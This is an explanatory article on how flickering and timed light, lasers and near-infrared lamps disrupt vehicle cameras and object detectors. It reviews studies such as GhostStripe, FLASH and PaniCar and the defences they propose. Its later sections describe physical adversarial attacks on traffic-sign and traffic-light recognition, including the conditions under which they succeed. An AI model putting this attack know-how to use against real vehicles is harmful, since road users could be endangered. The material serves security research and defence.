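Cameras with LED flicker mitigation rely mainly on longer exposures, according to Wittpahl and colleagues. A lamp at 90 Hz completes a cycle in 11.1 milliseconds, so an exposure of about 11 milliseconds catches light from practically any lamp that meets the 90 Hz minimum. A 70 Hz lamp that is on for a tenth of the time stays dark for nearly 13 milliseconds per cycle, so the same exposure can miss it.

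The sensor then has to collect light for 11 milliseconds in daylight without saturating. OMNIVISION lists three ways to do this. Split-pixel sensors put a more sensitive and a less sensitive element in each pixel. The less sensitive one can stay open long enough to catch the lamp, while the other records the shadows. Another design adds a small capacitor to store charge that would otherwise overflow from a full pixel. The third approach, chopping, divides a short exposure into slices and spreads them over a longer period.

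For the lamp in the example, a sensor could split its 1-millisecond exposure into ten slices of 0.1 milliseconds, one every millisecond. Each pulse would then overlap with exactly 0.1 milliseconds of the exposure, so the lamp would appear at a tenth of its full brightness in every frame, as it does to a driver. Shorter pulses could still fall between the slices.

All of these methods collect light over a longer period, so moving objects blur or leave a row of faint copies. Jamdar (2026), in *ISET-LFM*, calls this trade-off fundamental for split-pixel sensors. In a Samsung patent, *HDR image sensor with LFM and reduced Motion Blur*, Bitan and Hamami (2020) try to ease it by exposing the elements of a split pixel in separate bursts. The sensor maker onsemi notes that objects also move between exposures in temporal HDR, which leaves distorted shapes and false colours in the merged image. It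 offers simultaneous split-pixel exposure as the alternative.

Kühr and colleagues report in their survey of vehicle cameras that many automotive sensors already include flicker mitigation, often with proprietary algorithms. An outsider therefore can't easily predict how a particular car will record a particular lamp.

### Effects on recognition

Flicker can disrupt recognition even when a lamp never disappears. In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022) pointed network cameras at a motionless scene of model cars and people. They then counted the objects that YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, found in each frame. The count should have stayed constant but varied, so they removed the possible causes one at a time.

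With motion and video compression eliminated, the number of correct detections still changed by up to 13.0% of the true total from one frame to the next, and by up to 17.4% within ten frames, under a fluorescent lamp whose 120 Hz flicker most people can't notice. With a flicker-free lamp, the figures fell to 8.7% and 13.0%. The two sets of counts differed significantly at the 1% level.

The percentages are consistent with a scene of 23 objects. If that is the number, removing the flicker cut the largest jump between frames from three objects to two. This effect is real but modest, and removing video compression had already reduced the jump by the same amount. Paul and colleagues attribute much of the remaining instability to the camera's automatic adjustments to exposure and amplification. When they retrained the detector to cope with such changes, software that tracks objects between frames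 made about 40% fewer mistakes.

In the experiment, ordinary network cameras filmed a scene lit by a flickering lamp outside the picture. On the road, the lamp itself often carries the information. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads temporary speed limits at roadworks. Digital maps often lack these limits, so a car may have no other source for them.

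Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues' test drives included seven LED message boards. The camera captured three clearly, and the system read the correct speed limit from all three. Two others were blurred, mainly because of rain, low light and reflections in the windscreen. The images of the remaining two were missing parts of the text, which the researchers attribute to the timing of the LED pulses and the rolling shutter. The system could not reliably read any of these four. Seven boards are far too few to estimate how often the problem occurs, and none of the drives passed a digital speed limit sign that shows only a number.

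They also tried to repair the incomplete text by aligning two or three successive frames and taking the median value of each pixel. The result looked better to a person, but the text recognition software's confidence was often still too low for the output to be usable. Successive frames often lacked the same strokes, as the folding rule predicts when a board's pulse rate is close to a multiple of the frame rate. The median may have made matters worse, since it removes a stroke that appears in only one frame out of three. Using frames further apart did not help either, because the car's movement had changed the angle of view. They note that an earlier multi-frame method read digital speed signs accurately but produced only one result every two seconds. A car at 25 metres per second travels 50 metres in that time.

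Traffic signals matter more than message boards, but there are few measurements of how flicker affects their recognition. Jamdar points to a lack of public datasets that include the correct, flicker-free images, and offers simulated driving scenes to fill the gap. Some newer recognition software compares several frames to tell flashing signals from steady ones. If a camera records a steady red light as a slow pulse, this software could mistake it for a flashing red, which in the United States means that drivers must stop but may then proceed when the way is clear.

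### Collisions with emergency vehicles

The lights on police cars, ambulances and fire engines flash slowly enough for people to see, but the flashing can also affect an AI model in a way that people do not perceive. Researchers began to study this after a series of crashes between 2018 and 2021, in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, hit some 16 stationary emergency vehicles.

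The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation covering 830,000 cars. By June 2022 it had counted 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, which had injured 15 people and killed one, Fortune (2022) reported. The cars reacted late, according to NHTSA findings quoted in CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Upgrades Tesla Investigation Into Emergency Vehicle Crashes* (2022). In most of the crashes a collision warning sounded immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking came on in about half. Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than a second before the collision. Available video suggested that an attentive driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds, but CleanTechnica reported that none of the drivers took evasive action.

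In its closing report, NHTSA concluded that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were "insufficient for a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision". Tesla recalled all vehicles with Autopilot, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked. These conclusions are about driver supervision and do not explain why the cars themselves did not respond sooner.

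In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) looked for a possible reason in object detectors. A detector gives each object it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the driving software ignores objects that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more objects to be missed. The researchers suspected that flashing lights could push a real car's score below the threshold.

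The researchers filmed cars with emergency lights on the roof, using seven commercial driver assistance systems only as cameras: a Tesla Model 3, a car from an unnamed manufacturer, and dashboard cameras from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. They then ran the recordings through four openly available detectors, YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds* (Hope, 2024) covered an earlier version of the study, then called EpileptiCar, which used only the five dashboard cameras.

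In the first experiment, the front camera of a 2023 Tesla filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds. For the first half, with the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. When the lights came on, the scores swung widely, and those of YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN dropped below 0.4 at times. In two frames from another Tesla recording, SSD's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. Feldman and colleagues picked the first frame at random but do not say whether they picked the second the same way, so 0.03 may be close to the worst case.

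The likely cause is lens flare, in which light scatters inside the lens and spreads over the image of the car. To test the connection, the researchers measured a set of blue lights with a light sensor and found that they flashed about 1.3 times a second. The confidence of all four detectors rose and fell at the same rate. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame did not compensate for the drops in confidence.

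The type of light made a large difference. The researchers tested 14 flashing patterns, seven from a set of blue lights and seven from a set of blue and red lights. With the blue set, Faster R-CNN still found the car in 90% of frames at the strict threshold of 0.9. With the blue and red set, its confidence fell below 0.4 in 20% of frames. Colour alone probably does not explain the difference, because blue, yellow and red lights had similar effects in a separate test.

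Darkness made the drops worse. As daylight faded, Faster R-CNN's lowest score fell from 0.95 to 0.59. Many systems would still accept a score of 0.59, so this result is much milder than SSD's.

Changing the frame rate from 24 to 120 frames per second made no difference, which suggests that aliasing was not the cause. Longer exposures made the detector less stable, although they reduce the effect of LED flicker. The tests covered exposures from 2 to 33 milliseconds, including the 11 milliseconds that cameras use against pulsed LEDs. A setting that makes traffic lights more reliable on camera could therefore make emergency vehicles harder to detect at night.

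People at the scene would see the flashing lights and, in most cases, the car beneath them, but they could not see the detector's confidence fall. Feldman and colleagues did not test what observers notice, though people almost certainly notice emergency lights.

### Whether the lights explain the crashes

Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector and warn that their findings may not apply to it. They also could not obtain footage from the crashes, and they ask why the cars' radar did not detect the parked vehicles. "I do not claim that I know why Teslas crash into emergency vehicles," Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, said in a WIRED report that Ben-Gurion University reprinted as *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*.

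The experiments also differ from the crashes in distance. When the researchers varied the distance between camera and car, they tested only up to 30 metres, which a car on a motorway covers in about a second. Detection was best at 10 metres and worse at both 3 and 30, so the problem might grow at longer range, but nobody has published measurements at the distances where a fast car must start to brake.

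Eight seconds of visibility is also a long time for a flashing light to hide a vehicle, about ten flashes at 1.3 flashes a second. Even with the blue and red lights, Faster R-CNN's confidence was 0.4 or higher in 80% of frames, so a similar detector would probably have found the vehicle again between flashes. If so, the flashing alone would not explain the crashes unless the driving software ignored objects that kept disappearing or the effect was much stronger from far away. The warnings just before impact are consistent with late detection but do not show its cause.

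NHTSA nevertheless told Feldman and colleagues that it knew of some driver assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to emergency lights under certain circumstances, though it did not name a manufacturer or a cause. Tesla replied that its rewards program for reporting security flaws did not cover adversarial changes to the environment. Tesla's reply does not address the study's main point, that the lights of a real ambulance parked on the road can cause trouble without an attacker.

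### A proposed fix

Feldman and colleagues first tried four existing methods for removing flare from images. None raised the average confidence of the tested detectors above 0.6. Three of the four also took about 40 milliseconds or more per image, which is too slow for a camera running at 30 frames per second once detection time is added.

They then built their own system, Caracetamol. One neural network removes the flare from each frame and passes the cleaned frame to a copy of the car's detector. They had retrained this copy on night scenes with artificial emergency lights. The original detector still processes the original frame, and Caracetamol combines the two sets of detections so that the car does not lose anything it would have found before.

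On real YouTube videos of emergency vehicles, removing flare from the images and retraining the detector raised the average confidence of YOLOv3, an older version of YOLO, from 0.50 to 0.71. The share of its detections with confidence above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%, but the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so a system with a strict threshold would have done worse with the new detector alone. For Faster R-CNN, the two steps together raised the average from 0.63 to 0.81, and retraining without flare removal raised it to 0.80.

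YOLOv3 with flare removal took 20 to 26 milliseconds per frame, depending on the graphics card. These times include only one detector, but the complete system runs two, so a car would need enough computing power to run both at the same time. The evaluation measured confidence when detecting real vehicles, but not how often the system reported cars that were not there, an error that a detector trained to find cars behind glare might make.

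SSD, which had produced the drop from 0.98 to 0.03, improved least. Its average confidence rose from 0.49 to 0.56, and 44% of its detections still had a confidence of 0.5 or lower.

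## Timed light that exploits exposure

Traffic signals and emergency lights cause errors in cameras by accident. Since about 2020, researchers have shown that someone who controls when a lamp is on can cause similar errors on purpose and partly choose which ones. The attacks exploit either rolling shutters, which read out an image row by row, or temporal HDR, which merges several exposures into one picture.

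### Why changing light produces stripes

Because a rolling shutter exposes its rows one after another, a lamp that changes during readout adds different amounts of light to different rows. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, in *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), expressed this as an equation, which Guo and colleagues later used for their stop sign. The recorded value of the pixel in column u and row v is

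I(u, v) = I_amb(u, v) + I_lamp(u, v) × g(v)

I_amb is the picture under the surrounding light alone, and I_lamp is the picture that the lamp alone would produce at full brightness. The factor g(v) is the lamp's average brightness while row v collects light:

g(v) = (1 / t_exp) × ∫ f(t) dt, from t = v × t_ro to t = v × t_ro + t_exp

Here f(t) is the lamp's brightness at time t, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), t_exp is the exposure time, and t_ro is the time to read one row.

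A steady lamp only brightens the picture because g is the same for every row, but when the lamp's brightness changes, g can differ between rows, producing lighter and darker stripes. The stripes run straight across the lit area because g depends on the row but not on the column. If the lamp has red, green and blue elements that change separately, the stripes are coloured.

The equation also shows that g can change by at most t_ro / t_exp from one row to the next, because neighbouring rows share most of their exposure. On a sensor that takes 20 microseconds per row, a 1-millisecond exposure limits the change to 2% per row, so a full change from dark to bright takes at least 50 rows. A sign that is 100 rows tall in the picture has room for only a few soft stripes. With a 4-millisecond exposure, the same change would take at least 200 rows, twice the height of the sign. Bright surroundings also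 weaken the stripes. If sunlight contributes ten times as much light as the lamp at full brightness, the lamp can raise a pixel's value by at most 10%.

### Early attacks

Engineers first put these stripes to harmless uses. *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their stop sign study, mentions systems that send data from lamps to cameras, locate phones indoors and spoil unauthorised photographs. It also describes an attack on face recognition that Haoliang Li and others published in 2020. Flickering light put stripes on some training photographs, and those photographs were given false labels. The trained system then gave the false label whenever the same stripes appeared.

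Sayles and colleagues attacked a model without altering its training data. They lit everyday objects with LEDs, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to ResNet-101, a widely used image classifier. In ordinary light, it recognised a coffee mug every time. Under the flickering light, with an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, it labelled the mug as perfume in 84% of 167 photographs taken from different angles and distances. At 1/750 of a second, it did so in 72% of 194 photographs. At exposures longer than 1/250 of a second, the attack stopped working, as the limit on g would suggest.

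The attack could not produce every wrong label, because stripes can only tint whole rows of the image. In simulation, the classifier misclassified a mug as perfume 99% of the time, but a rifle as binoculars only 35% of the time.

Most adversarial examples have to be faint so that people don't notice them. Sayles and colleagues didn't limit the strength of theirs because they expected the flicker to be too fast to see. The stripes are therefore obvious in the photographs, but a bystander would presumably see only a mug under a lamp. Sayles and colleagues report no test of this with people. They expected such attacks to work mainly in low light or indoors.

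In *They See Me Rollin'* (2021), Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues aimed a flashing laser directly at the lens, so they did not have to light the scene. The laser produced stripes in the images from all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, including a webcam, a phone and several security cameras, but not in those from the one global-shutter camera.

To measure the effect on object detectors, the researchers recorded the stripes and overlaid them on driving and surveillance videos, producing about 7 million altered frames. Their main result is that the stripes can hide up to 75% of the objects a detector would otherwise find. In the most damaging condition, they hid up to 90% for SSD and 65% for Faster R-CNN, two of the detectors that Feldman and colleagues later tested with emergency lights. An object counted as hidden if no box in the altered frame overlapped its original box by more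 than half of their combined area, so some "hidden" objects may still have had a badly placed box. Overlays also cannot reproduce how a camera's automatic exposure would react to the laser.

Köhler and colleagues call the attack stealthy because software has trouble detecting it. They compared successive frames using standard measures of image similarity. With a threshold that caused no false alarms, one measure detected every attempt to blind the camera with constant light but only 6.55% of the striped frames. Someone close to the beam might well see it, though, because the lasers were red, green, blue or violet. They report no test with observers.

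In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) also aimed a laser at the camera, but used a coloured stripe to change the apparent colour of a traffic light. Across two recognition systems and five cameras, the highest success rate was 86.25% for making green look red and 30% for making red look green. The second error was much harder to cause but is more dangerous, because it can send a car through a red light, while the first may make a car brake for no reason. The attack worked in successive frames against a moving vehicle from more than 40 metres away. A driver looking at the signal would still see its true colour, but might notice the laser. The paper's abstract does not mention any test with observers.

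A global shutter is the most direct defence against stripes. All rows then have the same g, so the laser can only brighten or tint the whole picture. Köhler and colleagues point out that the laser can still blind the camera, and that replacing the cameras in existing systems would be expensive. Yan and colleagues propose redesigning the rolling shutter instead. One option, listed in Kühr and colleagues' survey of vehicle cameras, is to read the rows in random order. The lamp still affects some rows, but they are scattered across the picture and no longer form the planned stripe. Moving objects would presumably break up too, because neighbouring rows would come from different moments, and software would have to reassemble them.

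### Stripes that stay in place

A single misread frame may not affect a car, because driving software can combine results over time. Apollo, the self-driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, uses a 1.5-second window to determine what a traffic light shows. If the software reads a sign as "stop" in one frame, "no entry" in the next and "priority road" in the third, it can detect that something is wrong and hand control to the driver or stop the car. Guo and colleagues therefore wanted a stable error, in which the software gives the same wrong answer over enough consecutive frames.

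Stripes tend to drift through the picture, as the bands from an ordinary lamp do, unless the light is synchronized with the camera's frames. The sign also grows and moves in the picture as the car approaches, so stripes that fit it at 30 metres no longer fit at 15. GhostStripe, a system Guo and colleagues built, tracks the car and adjusts the light to correct for both problems.

The untargeted version of GhostStripe requires no equipment on the car. It makes the software misread the sign, but the attacker cannot choose which wrong sign the software reports. The targeted version gives the attacker that choice but requires prior physical access to the car to attach a sensor. Guo and colleagues suggest that a dishonest garage could provide this access. For both versions, the attacker needs the camera's specifications and a copy of the recognition model, or at least the ability to run it. Guo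 and colleagues note in the original conference paper that the system can attack only one vehicle at a time.

The researchers tested the attack outdoors with a real car, a full-size stop sign and the default main camera from Apollo's reference hardware. The car drove at about 10 km/h in partly cloudy daylight, and the camera could capture the whole sign from 32 metres away down to 10. An indoor model of the road at one-tenth scale let them vary the lighting and exposure. Their own recognition software, trained on German road signs, read every test sign correctly without the attack.

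The table shows the average share of frames the software misread on the outdoor drives. The results for both versions of GhostStripe are from attacks with full knowledge of the recognition model. The last column counts only frames misread as the most frequent wrong sign or, for the targeted version, as "priority road", the sign the researchers had chosen.

| Light on the stop sign | Any wrong sign | Same wrong sign |
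|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Method of Sayles and colleagues | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe, untargeted | 81.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe, targeted | at least 89.5% on every drive | 83.2% |

The best-known results, 94% of frames for the untargeted version and 97% for the targeted one, come from the best drives. In the untargeted case, the median for any wrong sign was 96.8% and the average was 81.5%, so the attack usually worked very well but failed badly on some drives. Keeping the stripes in place clearly helped. The method of Sayles and colleagues caused many errors, but the errors changed too often to look like a consistent reading of another sign.

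The tests at 10, 20 and 30 km/h showed no clear effect of speed. At 10 km/h the car takes about eight seconds to cover the 22 metres in which the camera can see the whole sign. At 50 km/h it would take 1.6 seconds, barely longer than Apollo's window for traffic lights. The attacker's equipment would also have to keep up with a picture that changes much faster. Guo and colleagues say very high speeds might require a faster system.

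The attack worked less well on some signs. In a test with a stationary camera, the untargeted version made the software misread 89.8% of frames showing a stop sign but only 54.8% of those showing a "yield" sign. When the attacker had no knowledge of the model's inner workings, the figure for "yield" was zero. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the sign's distinctive inverted triangle, since the coloured stripes do not change its shape. The attack, especially the targeted version, also succeeded less often when they gave the images from the drives to a different classifier. An attacker who guesses wrongly about a car's software would therefore have a lower success rate than those in the table.

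### Conditions that weaken the stripes

Exposure time matters most. The targeted attack worked at all tested distances with exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter. At 1/500, it worked well only when the sign was closer than the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 it never produced the sign the attacker had chosen. Guo and colleagues do not consider this a serious obstacle because moving cameras usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second to avoid blur.

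That argument is weaker for cameras designed to handle LED flicker, which may expose for about 11 milliseconds, more than five times as long as 1/500 of a second. With the 20-microsecond readout used above, g could change by at most 18% over the height of a 100-row sign. Such a camera would probably resist the attack, although sensors that combine long and short exposures might still record stripes in the short ones. Guo and colleagues did not test this.

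Sunlight shortens the camera's exposure, which sharpens the stripes, but it also makes the lamp's light less visible. In the laboratory, the attack succeeded less often as the surroundings became brighter, and Guo and colleagues expect an attacker to avoid places where the sun shines directly on the sign. At night the lamp would stand out more, but the camera would probably need a longer exposure. The attack should therefore work best in moderate daylight, such as the partly cloudy weather of the outdoor tests.

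In bright light, the attack's success dropped more quickly with distance on a stop sign with reflective sheeting than on a matte one. Real road signs are usually reflective, so results from matte signs may overstate the danger.

### What a driver would notice

A lamp that lights a stop sign in the daytime is odd, but a driver could easily dismiss it.

The claim that the flicker is invisible is less certain, even for a steady gaze. The light has to repeat its pattern with the camera's frames, about 30 times a second, to keep the stripes in place. People can see any part of the light that varies at that rate. Guo and colleagues designed the signal to avoid noticeable flicker at the frame rate, but they do not report how much remained.

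A driver could also see the flicker during eye movements as a phantom array, a trail of repeated images of the light, possibly in several colours. If the driver can see the lamp directly, daylight would hide the effect less at the lamp than on the sign's surface.

The conference paper outlines an experiment to test this, in which people would rate how suspicious a sign looks with no lamp, with an ordinary lamp, with the attacking lamp, and with malicious stickers or paint. The journal version does not report such an experiment. It is plausible that people would not notice GhostStripe, but there is no direct evidence yet.

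### Detecting and removing stripes

One way to catch the attack is to check whether the software keeps changing its mind. Guo and colleagues measure this by the entropy of the labels in a short window,

H = −Σ p_i × log p_i

where p_i is the share of frames with label i. If every frame has the same label, H is zero, and it rises as the labels become more varied. They set an alarm for high entropy and checked how often the attack escaped it. When the alarm wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of normal sequences, the targeted attack escaped on 73.3% of drives. A stricter setting, which wrongly flagged 5.3% of normal sequences, let it through on 30.3%. So even the targeted attack is often not stable enough to evade a strict check, but such a check would also raise frequent false alarms.

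The journal version adds a defence called GhostBuster, which looks for the stripes in the image of the sign. Its detector searches for places where the colour changes along whole rows, since the colour of a normal sign is fairly uniform from top to bottom. It found 95.9% of the attacked images from the road tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean ones. A neural network that the researchers trained on simulated stripes for the same task made no errors on simulated images but found only 73.8% of the real attacks, evidently because real stripes differed from the simulated ones.

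At 30 frames per second, an error rate of 1.5% means a false alarm about every two seconds while a sign is in view, if the errors are spread evenly. GhostBuster can tolerate these false alarms because its next step does little harm to clean images. In that step, a second neural network, the restorer, tries to remove the stripes and recover the sign's natural appearance. The classifier still identified every clean sign correctly after restoration.

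Restoration only partly worked on attacked signs. After restoration, the classifier correctly read 70.8% of the images it had previously misread. With the whole system running, it read every frame correctly on 5.8% of the drives and misread fewer than a fifth of the frames on 52.9%. On the other 47.1%, it misread at least a fifth. GhostBuster is therefore more useful for warning of an attack than for correcting its effects. Guo and colleagues suggest that the car alert the driver and rely on the restored sign only until the driver takes over.

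The two steps together take 24.4 milliseconds on the kind of computer used in autonomous vehicles, which is fast enough to finish between frames at 30 frames per second. Ordinary lamps could also trigger the detector, although Guo and colleagues surveyed city streets and saw no stripes from road lighting on signs. They designed GhostBuster only for this attack and do not expect it to stop attacks that look different.

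A second camera can help too, because stripes designed for one camera usually fail on another with a different lens or exposure. This only works if the car relies enough on the second camera. For traffic lights, Apollo uses its telephoto camera by default and the wide-angle one as a backup. A sign also covers more rows in a telephoto image, which leaves more room for stripes. Detailed digital maps could show which sign to expect, but they are costly to maintain and may not include temporary signs.

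### Why merged exposures need steady light

Temporal HDR creates an opening that does not depend on stripes. To merge exposures of different lengths, software can divide each recorded value by its exposure time, which gives an estimate of how bright the scene is, and then take a weighted average:

E = Σ (w_j × I_j / t_j) / Σ w_j

I_j is the value in exposure j, t_j is the length of that exposure, and w_j is the weight the software assigns based on the value's estimated reliability. In steady light, the exposures give similar brightness estimates. If a pulse of light falls in only one of three equally weighted exposures and makes the scene look ten times as bright there, the average is (1 + 1 + 10) / 3, or four times the true brightness.

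Domeke and colleagues' FLASH attack shines a pulsed light at the camera so that some exposures receive more of its light than others. Long exposures are more likely to catch a pulse, but the attacker does not need to know which exposure a pulse hits or how the camera merges the exposures.

The attack adds light, but it can make the picture darker. After merging the exposures, the camera compresses the brightness range to fit a screen. If the scene seems much brighter than it is, this step may darken the whole picture. Alternatively, the pulse may saturate the long exposure, and the software may then discard that exposure, leaving only the short ones, which contain little usable detail in the dark. Domeke and colleagues derive both explanations from published merging methods, but could not check them in commercial cameras, which do not give access to the separate exposures.

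### FLASH on seven cameras

Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras indoors in low light, with the lamp two metres away. They recorded video from each camera under four conditions: no added light, continuous light of the same measured strength, flashes at random frequencies, and FLASH. The continuous light was a control for brightness, and the random flashes tested whether any flashing light would have the same effect.

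The table gives the share of frames that were at least 80% darker under FLASH than in the matching recording with continuous light or random flashes. Domeke and colleagues call a drop of this size "extreme darkening".

| Camera | Against continuous light | Against random flashes | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | some frames turn dark |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | whole picture turns dark |
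| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | some frames turn dark |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% | mixed |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | picture becomes brighter |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | mostly brighter |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | local loss of contrast |

The results vary with the comparison as well as the camera. For the iPhone, the rate halves when random flashes are the comparison, so flashing in general may account for part of the effect. The typical iPhone frame was brighter under FLASH than in either comparison, which means its video alternated between bright and dark frames.

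The 80% threshold for "extreme darkening" is relative to the picture under continuous light, not the picture before the attack. In one comparison with the Wyze, a home security camera, the median brightness was 11.2 without added light, 68.2 with continuous light, 81.5 with random flashes and 9.0 with FLASH. A frame with a brightness of 11.2 would therefore count as extreme darkening, because it is about 84% darker than under continuous light. FLASH made the picture only about a fifth darker than it was without added light.

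Even so, the Wyze camera provides the best evidence that timing matters. It turns on a spotlight or infrared lighting when it classifies a scene as too dark. It did so in all 10 trials with FLASH and in none of the 20 trials with the other two lights. This result does not depend on how the researchers define darkening.

It is less certain that HDR is the cause. The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera ran without HDR, yet 27.0% of its frames were at least 50% darker under FLASH than under continuous light. Pulsed light can therefore disturb a camera that doesn't merge exposures, although brightness losses of 80% were much rarer on the HQ Camera than on the iPhone or the Wyze. Domeke and colleagues cite the HQ Camera as a reason not to attribute every dark frame to HDR.

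The effect weakens quickly as distance and surrounding light increase. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from about 61 units at two metres to 13 at eight, and even the light in a dim room suppressed most of the effect. In a simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it stayed below roughly 8% even at the closest range.

A bystander would see a bright lamp pointing at the camera. The lamp pulses so fast that it would probably look steady to someone gazing at it, so the person would not see the timing that causes the trouble. Domeke and colleagues do not claim that the lamp is invisible, and they report no test with observers.

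### FLASH on a driver assistance system

The eighth camera was a comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver assistance system OpenPilot. Domeke and colleagues installed it in a parked car and placed the lamp three metres in front of it. OpenPilot's screen showed a green planned path when the view was clear, and a red blocked path when an object was in front of the car and the lamp was off. With FLASH, it showed neither path.

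The darkening was strongest for a traffic cone. In 23 of 100 frames, the cone's part of the image was at least 50% darker than with the lamp off. In the worst frame, the contrast between the cone and its background, relative to the variation within each, fell by 90.8%. But in the median frame, the cone was more than three times as bright as with the lamp off.

Glare was the problem for the other targets. The image area showing a pedestrian was about four times as bright in the median frame and never became darker. A speed limit sign was about twice as bright, and the whole road scene was 63% to 73% brighter. Glare, lens flare and a dark horizontal band hid parts of the view. The band may come from the rolling shutter, since the row-exposure equation predicts bands from any lamp that pulses during readout.

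This test compared the timed light only with a lamp that was off. It lacked the continuous-light and random-flash controls that make the indoor results informative. A steady lamp three metres from the camera might also have caused glare and removed the path from the screen. Domeke and colleagues did not observe OpenPilot's internal decisions, and because the car was parked, the test could not show how a moving car would respond.

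### Rejecting the odd exposure

Sensors that capture bright and dark areas at the same moment avoid the gap between exposures that FLASH exploits. These include the split-pixel designs that some makers offer to reduce LED flicker. Domeke and colleagues do not expect the attack to transfer directly to such sensors, but they did not test any.

For cameras that merge successive exposures, the researchers propose checking each exposure before merging it. Their software compares its brightness with a clean or recent reference and leaves the exposure out if the difference is too large. They tested this on simulated night scenes with a short, a medium and a long exposure, adding the false light only to the long one. The software rejected the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the brightness of the final picture fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

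The perfect detection rate applies to a favourable case, in which only the long exposure is corrupted. Nobody has tested the method in the firmware of a commercial camera. Real lighting also changes abruptly, for instance when a car leaves a tunnel, and the software might then reject an accurate exposure. Without the long exposure, the picture loses detail in the shadows, which a driver assistance system may need most at night. The prototype also added about 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three times the interval between frames at 30 frames per second, though Domeke and colleagues had not optimised it for speed.

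## Signals outside the range of human senses

GhostStripe and FLASH use visible light whose timing people cannot perceive. Near-infrared light needs no special timing because people cannot see it. A steady infrared lamp can change how a road sign looks to a camera without an infrared filter, while the driver sees an ordinary sign.

### Why cameras record near-infrared light

A silicon pixel registers a photon, the smallest unit of light, when the photon frees an electron in the silicon, which takes about 1.12 electronvolts. A photon's energy in electronvolts is roughly 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so silicon can respond to wavelengths of up to about 1,100 nanometres, well beyond the roughly 760 nanometres at which human vision fades. The response weakens towards that limit because the thin light-sensitive layer absorbs less light at longer wavelengths, but it is still strong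 just outside the visible range. Kühr and colleagues, who built an infrared display to attack sign recognition, note that colour sensors typically have a local peak in sensitivity between about 800 and 900 nanometres.

If no infrared cut filter blocks infrared light, it appears in the picture as a false colour. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) explain in *Invisible Reflections* that the colour filters over the pixels all let some infrared through, and the pixels respond to it as they do to visible light. Just beyond the visible range, the red filters usually let through the most infrared, so it looks red. At longer wavelengths, the red, green and blue filters let through similar amounts, which should look grey. But cameras usually amplify red and blue more than green to make white objects look white in daylight, and this correction turns the infrared magenta or purple.

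Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, measured the effect on traffic signs and described it with a simple model:

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c × VIS_r

VIS_c is the value of colour channel c (red, green or blue) without the infrared lamp, IR_c is the value with it, and VIS_r is the red value without it. The factor ρ_c is largest for red and shrinks as the surroundings get brighter. Suppose it is 0.8 for red, 0.4 for green and 0.5 for blue in dim light. A grey patch with a value of 100 in every channel changes to 180, 140 and 150, which is pink. If brighter surroundings reduce the factors to a tenth of these values, the channel values are 108, 104 and 105, and the patch still looks grey.

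### Why some vehicle cameras lack a cut filter

A cut filter also removes infrared light that a car could use. Zimmer and colleagues write that filters add cost, make cameras less effective in low light and make lane markings harder to detect. Halogen headlamps emit a lot of near-infrared light, but white LEDs emit almost none, so a car with LED headlamps gains less from an unfiltered camera at night unless it also has an infrared lamp.

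It is unclear how many cars have cameras without an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues say that modern vehicles often lack the filter, and they mention infrared-sensitive systems from Mobileye and Mercedes. Sato and colleagues are more cautious because manufacturers seldom disclose such details. Both groups give the Tesla Model 3 as an example, citing the same 2021 study of an infrared attack.

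### Lamps aimed at cameras and lasers aimed at signs

In *I Can See the Light*, Wang, Yao and colleagues shone infrared LEDs directly into a car's camera. According to Sato and colleagues, the light could change the apparent colour of a traffic signal, make objects appear that were not there and disrupt the software that works out the car's position from its surroundings. The lamp had to stay pointed at the camera, which is difficult when the car is moving. LED light also spreads out quickly, so the attack needed a powerful lamp to work from 12 metres away.

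Sato and colleagues aimed an infrared laser at the sign instead, so they did not have to track the car. A laser beam stays narrow over long distances, and the sign's slightly rough surface scatters it towards cameras at many angles. A camera without an infrared-blocking filter records a bright, speckled spot.

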